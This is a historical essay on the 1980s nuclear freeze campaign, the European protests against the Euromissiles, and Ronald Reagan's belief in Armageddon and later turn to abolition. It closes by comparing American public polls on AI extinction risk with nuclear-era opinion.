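The campaign reached Congress earlier than its founders had planned, and legislators changed its demand. Forsberg wanted the two countries to freeze their arsenals, but the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution called on them to "decide when and how" to do so. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute that Reagan preferred. It passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but members had added so many qualifications that its meaning was unclear. Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

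This success was frustrating because members of Congress could tell frightened constituents that they supported a freeze and still vote for new weapons. Congress had held up money for the MX missile in December 1982, but only for about five months. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history.

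On March 23, 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous summer as "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. Like a fallout shelter, the shield was meant to provide protection without requiring anyone to trust the Soviet Union, and citizens only had to support it.

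Maar suggests that the campaign could not recover from this announcement. Its momentum in Washington may not have recovered, but the announcement did not quickly change public opinion. The House passed its resolution six weeks later, and support for a freeze was about as high in 1983 as in 1982. Maar also thinks support began to weaken after September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and made Americans more distrustful of Moscow.

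In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue. Reagan now spoke of compromise. In one speech he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, meeting an American couple and talking about their children. The freeze campaign's political arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat him, but he won easily. News coverage of the freeze had already fallen sharply, and in 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE.

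The political scientist David Meyer attributes the campaign's decline to the loss of a political opportunity. Early in Reagan's presidency, many moderate politicians and arms control experts were shut out of policy, and their criticism made the protesters look respectable. In April 1982, for example, Robert McNamara and three other former officials publicly urged NATO to consider renouncing the first use of nuclear weapons and sent Reagan an advance copy of their article, as a folder in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library shows. Once the administration softened its language and promised serious talks, such people could return to ordinary politics, and the activists lost allies who had made their campaign look capable of winning.

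Polls suggest that the freeze campaign lost a winnable goal before Americans became less afraid of war. By the end of 1983, the Senate had rejected the freeze, Congress had funded the MX missile, and the only obvious next step was to defeat a popular president. Americans' expectation of a world war was still high then and fell only later in the decade. However, these polls measured how likely people thought war was, not how much they worried about it, so some fear may have faded sooner.

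Activists' later campaigns also suggest that a winnable goal mattered. Cortright points out that SANE's membership kept rising after 1984. Campaigners against the MX missile helped cut the planned number from 200 to 50. Freeze activists also turned to a narrower demand, that Congress stop funding nuclear tests, and won it after several years of lobbying.

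## The European movement against the Euromissiles

Western European protesters had a narrower goal than the American freeze campaign, which wanted both superpowers to stop the entire arms race. The Europeans wanted to block 572 missiles that had not yet arrived and that each host government could still refuse. In some countries, a far larger share of the population protested than ever did in the United States.

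### The decision of December 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20. The new missile carried three warheads and was hard to find and destroy because it traveled by road. It could reach any Western European capital but not most of the United States. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in 1977 that the superpowers were limiting their long-range weapons while ignoring the imbalance in Europe. If the Soviet Union threatened Hamburg with SS-20s, Europeans might doubt that an American president would risk a Soviet strike on Chicago to protect it.

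On December 12, 1979, NATO (1979) responded with what became known as the "dual-track" decision. The United States would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, each with a single warhead, and withdraw 1,000 older warheads, while offering Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. All the Pershings would go to West Germany, within roughly ten minutes of targets in the western Soviet Union. The cruise missiles, which took hours to reach their targets but flew under radar, would go to Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands.

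The allies barely agreed on the missiles. Time's *NATO* reported that the Dutch, Belgians and Danes had raised objections and that only three countries were certain to host the missiles. The Dutch and Belgian governments put off deciding whether to take their share, so campaigners there could still try to influence the decision.

### The fear of becoming the battlefield

NATO meant the missiles to tie the United States more closely to Europe's defense, but many Europeans concluded that Washington could now fight a nuclear war and keep it confined to Europe.

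The historian E. P. Thompson made this case to a large British public. His *Protest and Survive* (Thompson, 1980) answered a letter to *The Times* from Michael Howard, a military historian at Oxford. Howard thought the cruise missiles made Soviet strikes on Britain "highly possible". He wanted serious civil defense, partly so that "political turbulence" after a first strike would not stop the government from threatening to retaliate. Thompson agreed that the missiles would attract an attack and asked why Britain should then accept 160 of them. The Americans would own and operate them. Parliament had debated them only after NATO had decided to deploy them. That debate lasted about five and a half hours and was Parliament's first on nuclear weapons in fifteen years.

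NATO planners reasonably replied that the new missiles made a war confined to Europe less likely, because a cruise missile fired from England would land on Soviet soil and Soviet leaders would hardly spare the United States for firing it. Thompson agreed that such a war would not stay confined to Europe, but he believed that some American strategists thought it would and might start one on that assumption.

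### The organizations

European activists could build on the revival that Wittner traces to 1975. The Dutch churches' Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) began a campaign in 1977 to rid the world of nuclear weapons, starting with the Netherlands. Because it had about 400 local groups, many Dutch people first heard about the missiles from someone they knew at church.

In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew from about 4,000 national members in 1979 to about 100,000 in the mid-1980s. It wanted Britain to give up its own nuclear weapons as well as refuse American ones. European Nuclear Disarmament (END), which Thompson helped to found, wanted both blocs to remove nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal". Supporters of its 1980 appeal included the painter Joan Miró, the Soviet dissident Roy Medvedev and a former prime minister of Hungary.

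In West Germany, activists meeting at Krefeld in November 1980 called on the government to withdraw its consent to the missiles. Organizers of the Krefeld appeal said more than four million people had signed it within three years.

The best-known protest began in August 1981, when 36 people, mostly women with a few men and children, set out from Cardiff to walk to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England that was to receive 96 of the cruise missiles. They asked for a televised debate with the government, got no answer, and set up a camp, which soon became women-only. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the base's nine-mile fence.

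### Where people marched

About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn on October 10, 1981. Crowds of 100,000 or more followed in London, Rome and Brussels that month, and some 400,000 people marched in Amsterdam in November. The demonstrations of October 1983, weeks before the first missiles were due, were larger. The crowd figures are approximate and come mostly from the organizers, who tend to overcount.

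| Country | Missiles planned | Government's position | Largest rally, October 1983 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 204 | Committed | Bonn, 500,000 | 0.8% |
| Britain | 160 | Committed | London, 400,000 | 0.7% |
| Italy | 112 | Committed | Rome, 500,000 | 0.9% |
| Belgium | 48 | Undecided | Brussels, 400,000 | 4% |
| Netherlands | 48 | Undecided | The Hague, 550,000 | 4% |

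Relative to population, the rallies were four to six times larger in the two countries where the government had not decided. Danger alone does not explain this, because a European war would have threatened all five countries, and West Germany most of all. Soviet missiles could also reach Paris as easily as Brussels, but NATO was sending no missiles to France, and the French protests stayed much smaller.

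This pattern suggests that people marched where there was a local decision they could still change. It may also have other causes. A Dutch or Belgian protester could get to the rally and back in a day, and both countries had dense networks of churches and unions. The French left was also unusually supportive of nuclear weapons. A proper test would compare how much people in each country worried about war.

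Klandermans and Oegema studied how people in one Dutch community came to join the rally in The Hague, or didn't. About three-quarters sympathized with the movement. Recruiters had reached four-fifths of the sympathizers, a sixth of those reached wanted to go, and about a third of those who wanted to go went. As a result, three or four people in every hundred attended. Even in the most active country in Europe, few sympathizers joined the protest, mostly because they knew about the rally but did not want to go.

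### Thompson's "exterminism" and Williams's objection

Thompson (1980) wrote a second, darker essay that year for fellow socialists, *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*. He complained that Marxists blamed the arms race on the intentions of one side, Western imperialism, when he thought the race had long since stopped serving anyone's intentions. Scientists wanted to try out their ideas, he argued, armed services competed for budgets, and designers were already working on the weapons of the year 2000, whatever diplomats were doing. Each side's new weapons justified the other's. By his figures, the two superpowers had 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979.

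He called this condition "exterminism", meaning those features of a society that push it in a direction "whose outcome must be the extermination of multitudes", even if nobody wants that outcome. Faster missiles also left leaders less time to think, so in a crisis a few technicians might make the decision. Imperialism had provoked its victims into resisting, but exterminism only made each superpower stronger against the other. He thought it probable that exterminism would "reach its historical destination".

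The critic Raymond Williams, a friend and ally, thought such language encouraged the fatalism that Thompson was fighting. Thompson had written that weapons seem to grow "as if possessed by an independent will". In *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, Williams argued that nuclear weapons had been "consciously sought and developed". Governments already bombing cities had paid for the first atomic bomb so that they could bomb them more thoroughly. If people chose these weapons, other people can choose differently, but they cannot campaign against a process that no one controls. In Verso Books' *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, Mike Davis similarly admired Thompson's call to act but questioned his pessimism.

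Williams also noticed that when activists disagreed about strategy, they tended to fall back on describing the horrors of nuclear war. He thought this was a weak argument for disarmament, because supporters of deterrence agreed about the horrors and used them to argue for keeping the weapons.

Thompson had made much the same charge against Howard. In *Protest and Survive* he warned that strategists' calm vocabulary accustoms people to nuclear war and so "encourages resignation". He also thought such a war "not only possible but probable". But he was "reluctant to accept that this determinism is absolute", and concluded, "Protest is the only realistic form of civil defence."

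Thompson answered his critics more fully a decade later in *The Ends of Cold War*. He conceded that where he had suggested a determined historical process, "some of the criticisms are just". He explained that he had written early in 1980, before there was a mass movement, and had wanted to shake Marxists out of their inaction. He regarded the essay as the negative half of an argument. The positive half was a 1981 lecture, published as *Beyond the Cold War* (Thompson, 1982), in which he described the Cold War as a habit that powerful interests on each side kept going, which implies that it could be broken.

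Thompson's activism was a better reply to fatalism than his theory. He had expected catastrophe since at least 1950, when he wrote about it in a long poem, and called this expectation "no doubt discreditable". He still spent much of the 1980s working for the movement. He campaigned against a decision that ministers had made on a particular date and could reverse, which is closer to Williams's picture of the arms race than to his own. Like the activists in Darland's survey, he thought catastrophe likely but worked to prevent it. Some readers of his exterminism essay may well have found it paralyzing instead.

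### After the missiles arrived

The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common on November 14, 1983. Eight days later the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 to go ahead with deployment, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. Thompson had suggested that the successful arrival of the missiles might be a "point-of-no-return". Such a deadline can motivate people to protest before it passes, but it also gives them a reason to stop afterward.

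Many protesters did go home, and the national marches in Britain and West Germany shrank. CND's membership began to fall in the second half of the 1980s. Elections had not helped the movement. As Halliday points out in *A Reply to Edward Thompson*, no NATO country elected a government opposed to the missiles. Helmut Kohl won the West German election of March 1983, and Margaret Thatcher's government, which saw the issue as a vote winner, won re-election that June.

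Others moved into party politics. The Greens entered the West German parliament in 1983. That November the Social Democrats, by then in opposition, voted overwhelmingly against the missiles at a party congress. Schmidt was among the few who still supported them.

The people who kept protesting usually could still influence a decision or had a local task. The Dutch could still influence a decision because in June 1984 their government said it would accept its 48 missiles if the Soviet Union had added any SS-20s by November 1985. Campaigners used the delay to collect about 3.75 million signatures, equal to a quarter of the population and more than the freeze petition drew in the United States. The government accepted the missiles anyway, but the superpowers reached a treaty before any arrived.

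In Britain, the Cruisewatch network followed the missile convoys whenever they left Greenham for exercises, so that the army could not move them in secret. For years, West Germans held sit-ins in front of the Pershing base at Mutlangen, and the police arrested thousands of them. In October 1986, well over 100,000 people demonstrated near a cruise missile base in the Hunsrück hills. Some women stayed at Greenham until 2000, nine years after the last missiles left. By then the camp had become their way of life, and they had taken up other causes.

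In *From protest to survival*, Thompson (1986) admitted that five years of protest had not reduced the arsenals, but claimed that the movements had become a "watching presence" and that the real deterrent to using the weapons was leaders' fear of outraging world opinion. This claim is hard to test, but it let activists take partial credit for each year without a war, which may have helped them carry on.

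### Support from the Soviet bloc

Critics said Moscow was behind the movement, and the claim had some basis in one part of it. East Germany financed a small West German party, the German Peace Union, whose officials helped organize the Krefeld appeal. East Germany's secret police also supported Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers. The Krefeld appeal suited Soviet interests because it called on Bonn to refuse the American missiles without making any demands of Moscow about the SS-20s.

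Most of the movement does not fit this description. Dutch churches, British Labour voters and West German Social Democrats had their own reasons to object to the missiles, and most people who signed at Krefeld had probably never heard of the German Peace Union. END was openly hostile to Soviet policy. Thompson called the SS-20 "foul and totally unnecessary" and insisted that Western activists work with independent groups in the East, because governments could too easily dismiss a movement that seemed allied with the other side. The head of the official Soviet Peace Committee accused END of splitting the peace movement. East German police harassed young people who wore the badge of an unofficial peace group, "Swords into Ploughshares".

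Soviet-bloc money probably made the Krefeld appeal bigger and more one-sided than it would otherwise have been, but it cannot explain why half a million people demonstrated in The Hague.

### Who brought about the treaty?

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, in Asia as well as Europe. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

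Supporters of NATO credit its firmness. ENRS's *NATO's Double-Track Decision* contends that Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor keep up with a technological race, so the 1979 decision began the end of their superpower status. Moscow did worry about the Pershings, and it had refused to scrap its SS-20s while NATO had nothing comparable to trade. But NATO's missiles were in place from the end of 1983, and for more than a year Soviet leaders responded by leaving the talks and moving more missiles into Eastern Europe. NATO's firmness explains why they had something to gain from a bargain, though it is a weaker explanation of why they made one in 1987.

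The movement's strongest claim to influence concerns the terms of the INF Treaty. "Zero" was a popular demand in Western Europe before it was American policy. Reagan adopted it on November 18, 1981, five weeks after the Bonn rally, when he offered to cancel the new missiles if Moscow dismantled its own. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it, as it did. Zero was still the official American position when Gorbachev accepted it, so Washington could hardly back out.

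Halliday, who sympathized with the movement, concluded that it had not played a major role in ending the Cold War. He quoted Thompson against him: "The end of politics is to act, and to act with effect." Halliday's evidence is strong that the protesters did not stop the missiles, but it is weaker on whether they influenced the treaty, because a government can win an election and still make concessions to calm its opponents.

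Gorbachev's decisions best explain the timing of the missile agreement. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, he refused any missile agreement without limits on Reagan's planned missile shield. He dropped that condition in February 1987, two weeks after the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had publicly urged him to. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) lists other outsiders whose ideas reached his advisers, including an international doctors' group and the commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, which argued for "common security", the idea that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened. Activists helped to spread that idea, but Gorbachev also needed to spend less on weapons because the Soviet economy was failing.

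If the protesters had won in 1983, NATO would have had no new missiles to trade. Gorbachev might have kept the SS-20s, or he might have scrapped them anyway, as he later cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The treaty he and Reagan signed was close to what END had asked for on these missiles and went well beyond the Krefeld appeal.

### Missiles in Europe since 2019

The treaty lasted until August 2, 2019, when the United States withdrew. Washington had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a cruise missile that broke the treaty's limits, and NATO agreed. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own.

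In July 2024 the American and German governments announced that the United States would begin stationing long-range missiles in Germany in 2026, this time with conventional warheads. France, Germany, Italy and Poland agreed the same month to develop their own ground-launched missile. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by its promise not to deploy such weapons first.

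Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Berlin in October 2024 against the planned missiles and for peace talks over Ukraine. The crowd was small compared with those of 1983. The missiles were not nuclear, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had persuaded many Germans that they needed protection. The German parliament also did not vote on the plan, so opponents had no scheduled decision to organize around.

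## Ronald Reagan: belief in Armageddon and the turn to abolition

In 1968, Ronald Reagan told a magazine that biblical prophecies of the end of the world seemed to be coming true. He was still saying so as president, when he had the authority to launch thousands of nuclear weapons. Critics feared that he would see nuclear war as God's plan and do little to prevent it. Yet in 1986 he told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that he would be glad to get rid of every nuclear weapon, and in 1987 he signed the INF Treaty.

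### What Reagan said about Armageddon

In the Book of Revelation, Armageddon is the place where the world's armies gather for a last battle between good and evil. Reagan seems to have become interested in it after Israel captured the Old City of Jerusalem in 1967. Larry Jones and Gerald Sheppard, two critics of his views, collected his remarks in the theological journal TSF Bulletin (1984). In 1968 Reagan said the evangelist Billy Graham had told him that so many prophecies had never before come true in so short a time. In September 1970 he told a group of religious visitors that the signs of Armageddon included the founding of Israel in 1948. Then, during a prayer, one of the visitors, George Otis, prophesied that Reagan would live in the White House.

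Some of the evidence is secondhand. In *Reagan Recants*, the journalist Daniel Schorr repeats an account by James Mills, a Democratic leader of the California Senate. Mills said Reagan told him at dinner in 1971 that "everything is in place for the battle of Armageddon". Mills was a political opponent and published this fourteen years later. But Reagan said much the same on television in 1980, when he told the preacher Jim Bakker that "we may be the generation that sees Armageddon".

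Reagan's diary is better evidence of what he thought in private. On May 15, 1981, after a meeting about Lebanon, he wondered whether "we are destined to witness Armageddon". In his entry for June 7, after learning that Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, he wrote, "I swear I believe Armageddon is near." He returned to the White House that afternoon and dealt with the bombing. Both remarks are single sentences among notes on the day's business.

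On October 18, 1983, Reagan telephoned Thomas Dine, a pro-Israel lobbyist, and wondered aloud about Armageddon and "if we're the generation that is going to see that come about". Dine confirmed the transcript of the call, according to an Associated Press report that The New York Review of Books (1984) reprinted. When reporters asked about the remark that December, Reagan said he had never discussed the subject publicly, apparently forgetting the Bakker interview. He agreed that he had thought about it, but "[n]ot to the extent of throwing up my hands" (Reagan Library, 1983). He said that whichever generation was alive when the time came would "have to go on doing what they believe is right".

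This is the closest he came to saying how the belief affected his conduct. He refused to resign himself to Armageddon, but he did not say that anyone could stop it, so he may still have thought it inevitable.

The question came up again in Reagan's second debate with Walter Mondale, on October 21, 1984, when the journalist Marvin Kalb asked whether the country was heading for a nuclear Armageddon. According to the Miller Center's transcript, Reagan called his remarks "philosophical discussions" and said that nobody knows whether Armageddon is "a thousand years away or day after tomorrow". He added that he had therefore never said "we must plan according to Armageddon". He then repeated that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and turned to missile defense.

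### Lindsey's prophecy and its believers

Reagan took his version of prophecy largely from Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth*. It had 15 million copies in print by 1984, according to Time's *Prophecies of the last days surface as a campaign issue* (1984). Herbert Ellingwood, a longtime aide, told a reporter that Reagan had read the book and often discussed it.

Lindsey was a dispensationalist, one of a group of Protestants who divide history into eras ordained by God. In their usual account of the end times, God first lifts true Christians into heaven (the "rapture"). The Soviet Union then invades Israel and meets disaster, an Antichrist rules the world, and Christ returns after Armageddon to reign for a thousand years. Lindsey expected the armies to use nuclear weapons. Christians who believe Christ will return before the thousand-year reign are called premillennialists.

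A president who believed Armageddon was coming might see arms talks as pointless, or even welcome the war. Jones and Sheppard went further and argued that Otis's version of the doctrine implied an American first strike to save Israel. In October 1984 the Christic Institute, a liberal policy group, organized a statement against the "ideology of nuclear Armageddon", which more than 100 religious leaders signed. The Courier-Journal reported that one speaker at their press conference called the doctrine "fatalism" and "hopelessness".

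Christianity Today's *Critics Fear that Reagan Is Swayed* printed the replies. Jerry Falwell said that most evangelicals did not expect a nuclear war. John Walvoord, president of the seminary where Lindsey had studied, thought Lindsey had gone beyond its teaching, because Scripture did not describe a nuclear exchange. He said a premillennialist had "just as much obligation to work for arms control as anyone else".

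People who believe the end is coming but don't know when still have to decide what to do this year. The critics had assumed that such believers would not try to change the outcome. James Watt, Reagan's first interior secretary, became notorious for telling Congress in 1981 that he did not know how many generations would pass before the Lord returned. Critics seldom quoted the rest of his sentence, in which he said that the country had to leave enough resources for those generations.

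Surveys suggest that such beliefs can encourage and discourage action at the same time. *Reluctant Warriors* (Wilcox, Linzey and Jelen 1991) studied members of Falwell's Moral Majority in Indiana and Arkansas. Premillennialists tended to think political activity was futile because the millennium was coming anyway. But they also tended to believe that the Devil took an active part in human affairs, which made them more favorable to political activity. Everyone surveyed had joined a political organization, so the survey probably missed believers who had given up on politics.

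*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which Matthew Billet and colleagues questioned 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each person read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them, such as spending a huge share of the national budget. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support such measures. Supporting a measure in a survey requires no sacrifice, and the data can't establish that the beliefs caused the answers. But the results suggest that Reagan's critics should have focused less on how soon he expected Armageddon than on whether he thought people could influence it.

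### From 1945 to the missile shield

Reagan had opposed nuclear weapons long before he was known for talking about prophecy. Peterson notes that in 1945, when Reagan was an actor, he belonged to a group that wanted international control of atomic energy and the abolition of atomic weapons. He then spent decades arguing for a stronger military, but in March 1982 he told an audience in Oklahoma City that a nuclear freeze did not go far enough.

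Reagan spent most of his televised speech of March 23, 1983, arguing for a larger defense budget, and showed aerial photographs of Soviet-built bases. Near the end he asked whether it would not be better "to save lives than to avenge them", and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He admitted that this might take until the end of the century, and that a country with both a missile shield and missiles of its own might look as though it was preparing to attack.

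Reagan disliked deterrence because a president under attack could respond only by killing millions of people. Martin Anderson, a campaign adviser, recalled taking him in 1979 to the underground command center in Colorado that watched for missiles. The officers there said they could track a Soviet missile but not stop it. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's deputy national security adviser at the time of the speech, later told the biographer Lou Cannon that Reagan imagined Armageddon as a nuclear catastrophe and wanted a shield to protect the country from it. If McFarlane was right, dread of Armageddon helped produce the policy. His account is a recollection, however, and Peterson presents the speech as part of an attack on the freeze campaign after the Republicans' losses in the 1982 elections. Reagan could have had both motives.

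### The autumn of 1983

On October 10, 1983, Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David, six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that day that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy. Eight days later he was still talking about Armageddon, in a telephone call with Dine.

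From November 7 to 11, NATO staffs practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. A board of presidential advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". But the historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found little sign in Soviet-bloc records that leaders in Moscow expected an attack. In a 2023 article, David Craig goes far beyond the evidence when he claims that the Soviets came within seconds of starting a world war that fall.

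Able Archer is also hard to connect with what Reagan did next, because American intelligence agencies did not examine the Soviet reaction closely until the following spring. On November 18, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan discussed new channels to Moscow with George Shultz. His diary entry that day did not mention Able Archer, but it did say that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them.

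The same day, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". Craig quotes him as comparing the briefing to the ABC film, a comparison Reagan made in his 1990 memoir, not in the diary. The military had been preparing the briefing for two years at his request, so the film did not prompt it. In the diary he dismissed the film as "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and planned to "take it over" by saying that it showed why his policies should continue.

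That December he told reporters that the film seemed to have had no lasting impact, perhaps because it gave viewers no idea what to do. He had no regrets about calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. He hoped that once the two countries began to reduce their nuclear weapons, Moscow would see the sense in "eliminating them totally".

In his "Ivan and Anya" speech on January 16, 1984, Reagan said he dreamed of seeing nuclear weapons "banished from the face of the Earth". He also said the United States was in its strongest position in years to build a working relationship with the Soviet Union.

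### Reykjavik

Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986, to discuss cuts to their nuclear arsenals. On the second afternoon, the proposals grew until Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev answered that they could do it.

The talks then broke down over the missile shield. Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating once the weapons were gone, and he had been offering since 1983 to share it with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, pointing out that the United States would not even share milking machines. Mondale had also been skeptical in the 1984 debate. He said that he would never hand the Soviets such technology, and that a Pentagon official thought the shield posed eight problems, each harder than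 building the atomic bomb.

The Strategic Defense Initiative made abolition seem safe to Reagan, but his commitment to it kept him from agreeing to abolition with Gorbachev. The two leaders probably could not have carried out such an agreement anyway, since they still had to persuade other nuclear powers, the Senate and their own generals.

### Three explanations and the dates

Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that abolition was Reagan's aim all along and that both the buildup and the shield were means to it. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he turned from confrontation to conciliation between October 1983 and January 1984, after the film, the briefing and Able Archer had frightened him. A third explanation is that the freeze campaign, the European protests and nervous allies pushed him to change course. The table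 compares his remarks about Armageddon with what he said and did about nuclear weapons.

| | On Armageddon | On nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | | Joins a group that favors abolition |
| 1968–71 | Says the prophecies are coming true | |
| 1980–81 | "We may be the generation"; two diary entries | Offers to cancel the Euromissiles if Moscow scraps its own |
| 1982 | | Says a nuclear war "must never be fought" |
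| March 1983 | | Proposes a missile shield |
| October 1983 | Calls Dine | Watches *The Day After* |
| January 1984 | | Says he dreams of banishing nuclear weapons |
| October 1984 | Says nobody knows the date | Proposes sharing the shield and abolishing the weapons |
| October 1986 | | Discusses total abolition with Gorbachev |

The dates support Lettow's argument that Reagan had long aimed to abolish nuclear weapons. Reagan had proposed eliminating a whole class of missiles and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, before he saw *The Day After* or heard the briefing on the US nuclear war plan. Lettow's account is weaker on timing, because a lifelong aim cannot explain why Reagan changed his tone in January 1984.

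Fischer is right that the change came fourteen months before Gorbachev took power, so Reagan was not merely responding to a friendlier Soviet leader. But "reversal" is too strong, because Reagan had sent Leonid Brezhnev a conciliatory handwritten letter in April 1981 and met privately with the Soviet ambassador in February 1983. He had another reason to change his tone. According to Time's *The two candidates evade more issues than they elucidate*, he told acquaintances in 1984 that rearmament had made the country strong enough to give negotiation a higher priority.

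Public pressure could also explain the softer language. 1984 was an election year, and *Public mood*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* that year, reported that Americans seemed ready for more far-reaching arms control agreements. Public pressure is a much weaker explanation for Reykjavik. By then Reagan could not run again, the freeze campaign had faded, and abolition went further than the allied governments wanted. Margaret Thatcher was so alarmed that she flew to Camp David the next month to make sure he still supported deterrence.

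The film deserves only a small part of the credit for Reagan's turn to abolition. It depressed him when he was already thinking about nuclear war, and it may have made the briefing more vivid. But it did not give him the goal of abolition, and he wrote at the time that it confirmed his policy.

### Power, a shield and a partner

Unlike most Americans, Reagan had obvious power to affect whether a nuclear war happened. He could propose a treaty, order research or write to the Soviet leader. He could also start the war himself. In his memoir, he recalled with horror that a president might have six minutes to decide "whether to unleash Armageddon", using the word for something a person would choose to do.

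Religion may have strengthened Reagan's sense that he could act. After a gunman nearly killed him in March 1981, he wrote that he owed his life to God. He later said that coming so close to death made him feel he should use his remaining years to reduce the threat of nuclear war. Critics worried about his belief that God had planned the end of the world, but he also seems to have believed that God had given him a part in preventing a war.

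The missile shield gave Reagan a remedy to believe in, which raised what fear-appeal researchers call response efficacy, the belief that a remedy will work. His confidence in the shield did not depend on the evidence for it, which was poor.

Reagan had no negotiating partner until 1985. Three Soviet leaders had died in less than two and a half years, and the arms talks had collapsed. After he and Gorbachev began to meet, he spoke of war more as something people could avoid. In December 1987, days before they signed the INF Treaty, he said that some of the treaty's opponents had, in their deepest thoughts, "accepted that war is inevitable". Schorr took this as a break with the religious right and with Reagan's own past. It was certainly a break with his allies, but in 1983 Reagan had already refused to resign himself to war.

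Reagan's case disproves the claim that anyone who expects Armageddon will give up on preventing a war. It doesn't show how often such people keep trying, or whether Reagan would have done so as a private citizen. One clue is that he favored abolition before he had power and worked toward it as president before he had a Soviet partner, though he got a treaty only after Gorbachev arrived. The Moral Majority members in Indiana and Arkansas shared some of his beliefs about prophecy but had no power to arrange a summit.

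## Warnings about AI: what the nuclear record can and cannot guide

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now warn that it could kill everyone. They fear that companies will create "superintelligence", meaning systems far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to control it. Campaigners who want to prevent this have taken the nuclear freeze as their model, and some have borrowed its name. The public's response also seems similar to its response to nuclear weapons, in that most Americans say the danger is real but very few have joined a protest about it.

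### What people tell pollsters

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) collects several national polls of American adults. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 (1,770 people) | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, same poll | How likely is AI to get beyond human control? | 63% somewhat or very likely |
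| Public First, September 2026 (2,064 people) | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Public First, same poll | Is AI "good enough" to pause development now? | 48% pause, 31% carry on |
| Pew, mid-2026 | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI? | 52% more concerned, up from 37% in 2021 |

Public First interviewed people just after a burst of warnings from AI researchers, and SmarterArticles concludes that the warnings raised public belief in the danger. The two polls can't show that, because they asked different questions, and a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. Neither question specified a time frame. In the 1980s, many high school seniors expected annihilation in their lifetimes and still planned to marry, apparently because it did not seem imminent.

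Young people have become gloomier about AI. Pew found that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about it, the first majority in that age group. Among Americans aged 14 to 29, Gallup found that the share who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27 to 18 percent, while the share who felt angry rose from 22 to 31 percent. Sandman and Valenti wanted antinuclear activists to encourage both anger and hope, but only anger has grown among these young people. However, Gallup's figures are for hope about AI itself, which is different from hope that people can control it.

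The SmarterArticles essay finds it strange that people can read a warning of extinction and open a chatbot within the hour. Sandman was similarly puzzled by parents who expected a nuclear war but still saved for college. Fiske's explanation, that most people do little about any political issue, applies to both cases. The essay also infers that AI ranks low among Americans' worries from its absence from a list of 16 problems in a March 2026 Gallup survey, but the list only shows what Gallup chose to ask about.

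These polls mostly don't measure whether people think they can do anything about the danger, which was the most informative question in the nuclear surveys. Tyler and McGraw found that activists and survivalists both took nuclear war seriously but differed over whether citizens could prevent it. A poll that measures only belief in the danger would put them in the same group. Matthew Billet's survey, which included unregulated AI among its risks, came closer with a question about whether people expected God to end the world.

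A single poll also cannot show whether a warning makes anyone more willing to act. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a researcher's warning, the same warning with a specific demand, or neither, and then count how many in each group write to Congress. The fear-appeal experiments suggest that adding the demand would help, but most of them were about health.

### The autumn of 2026

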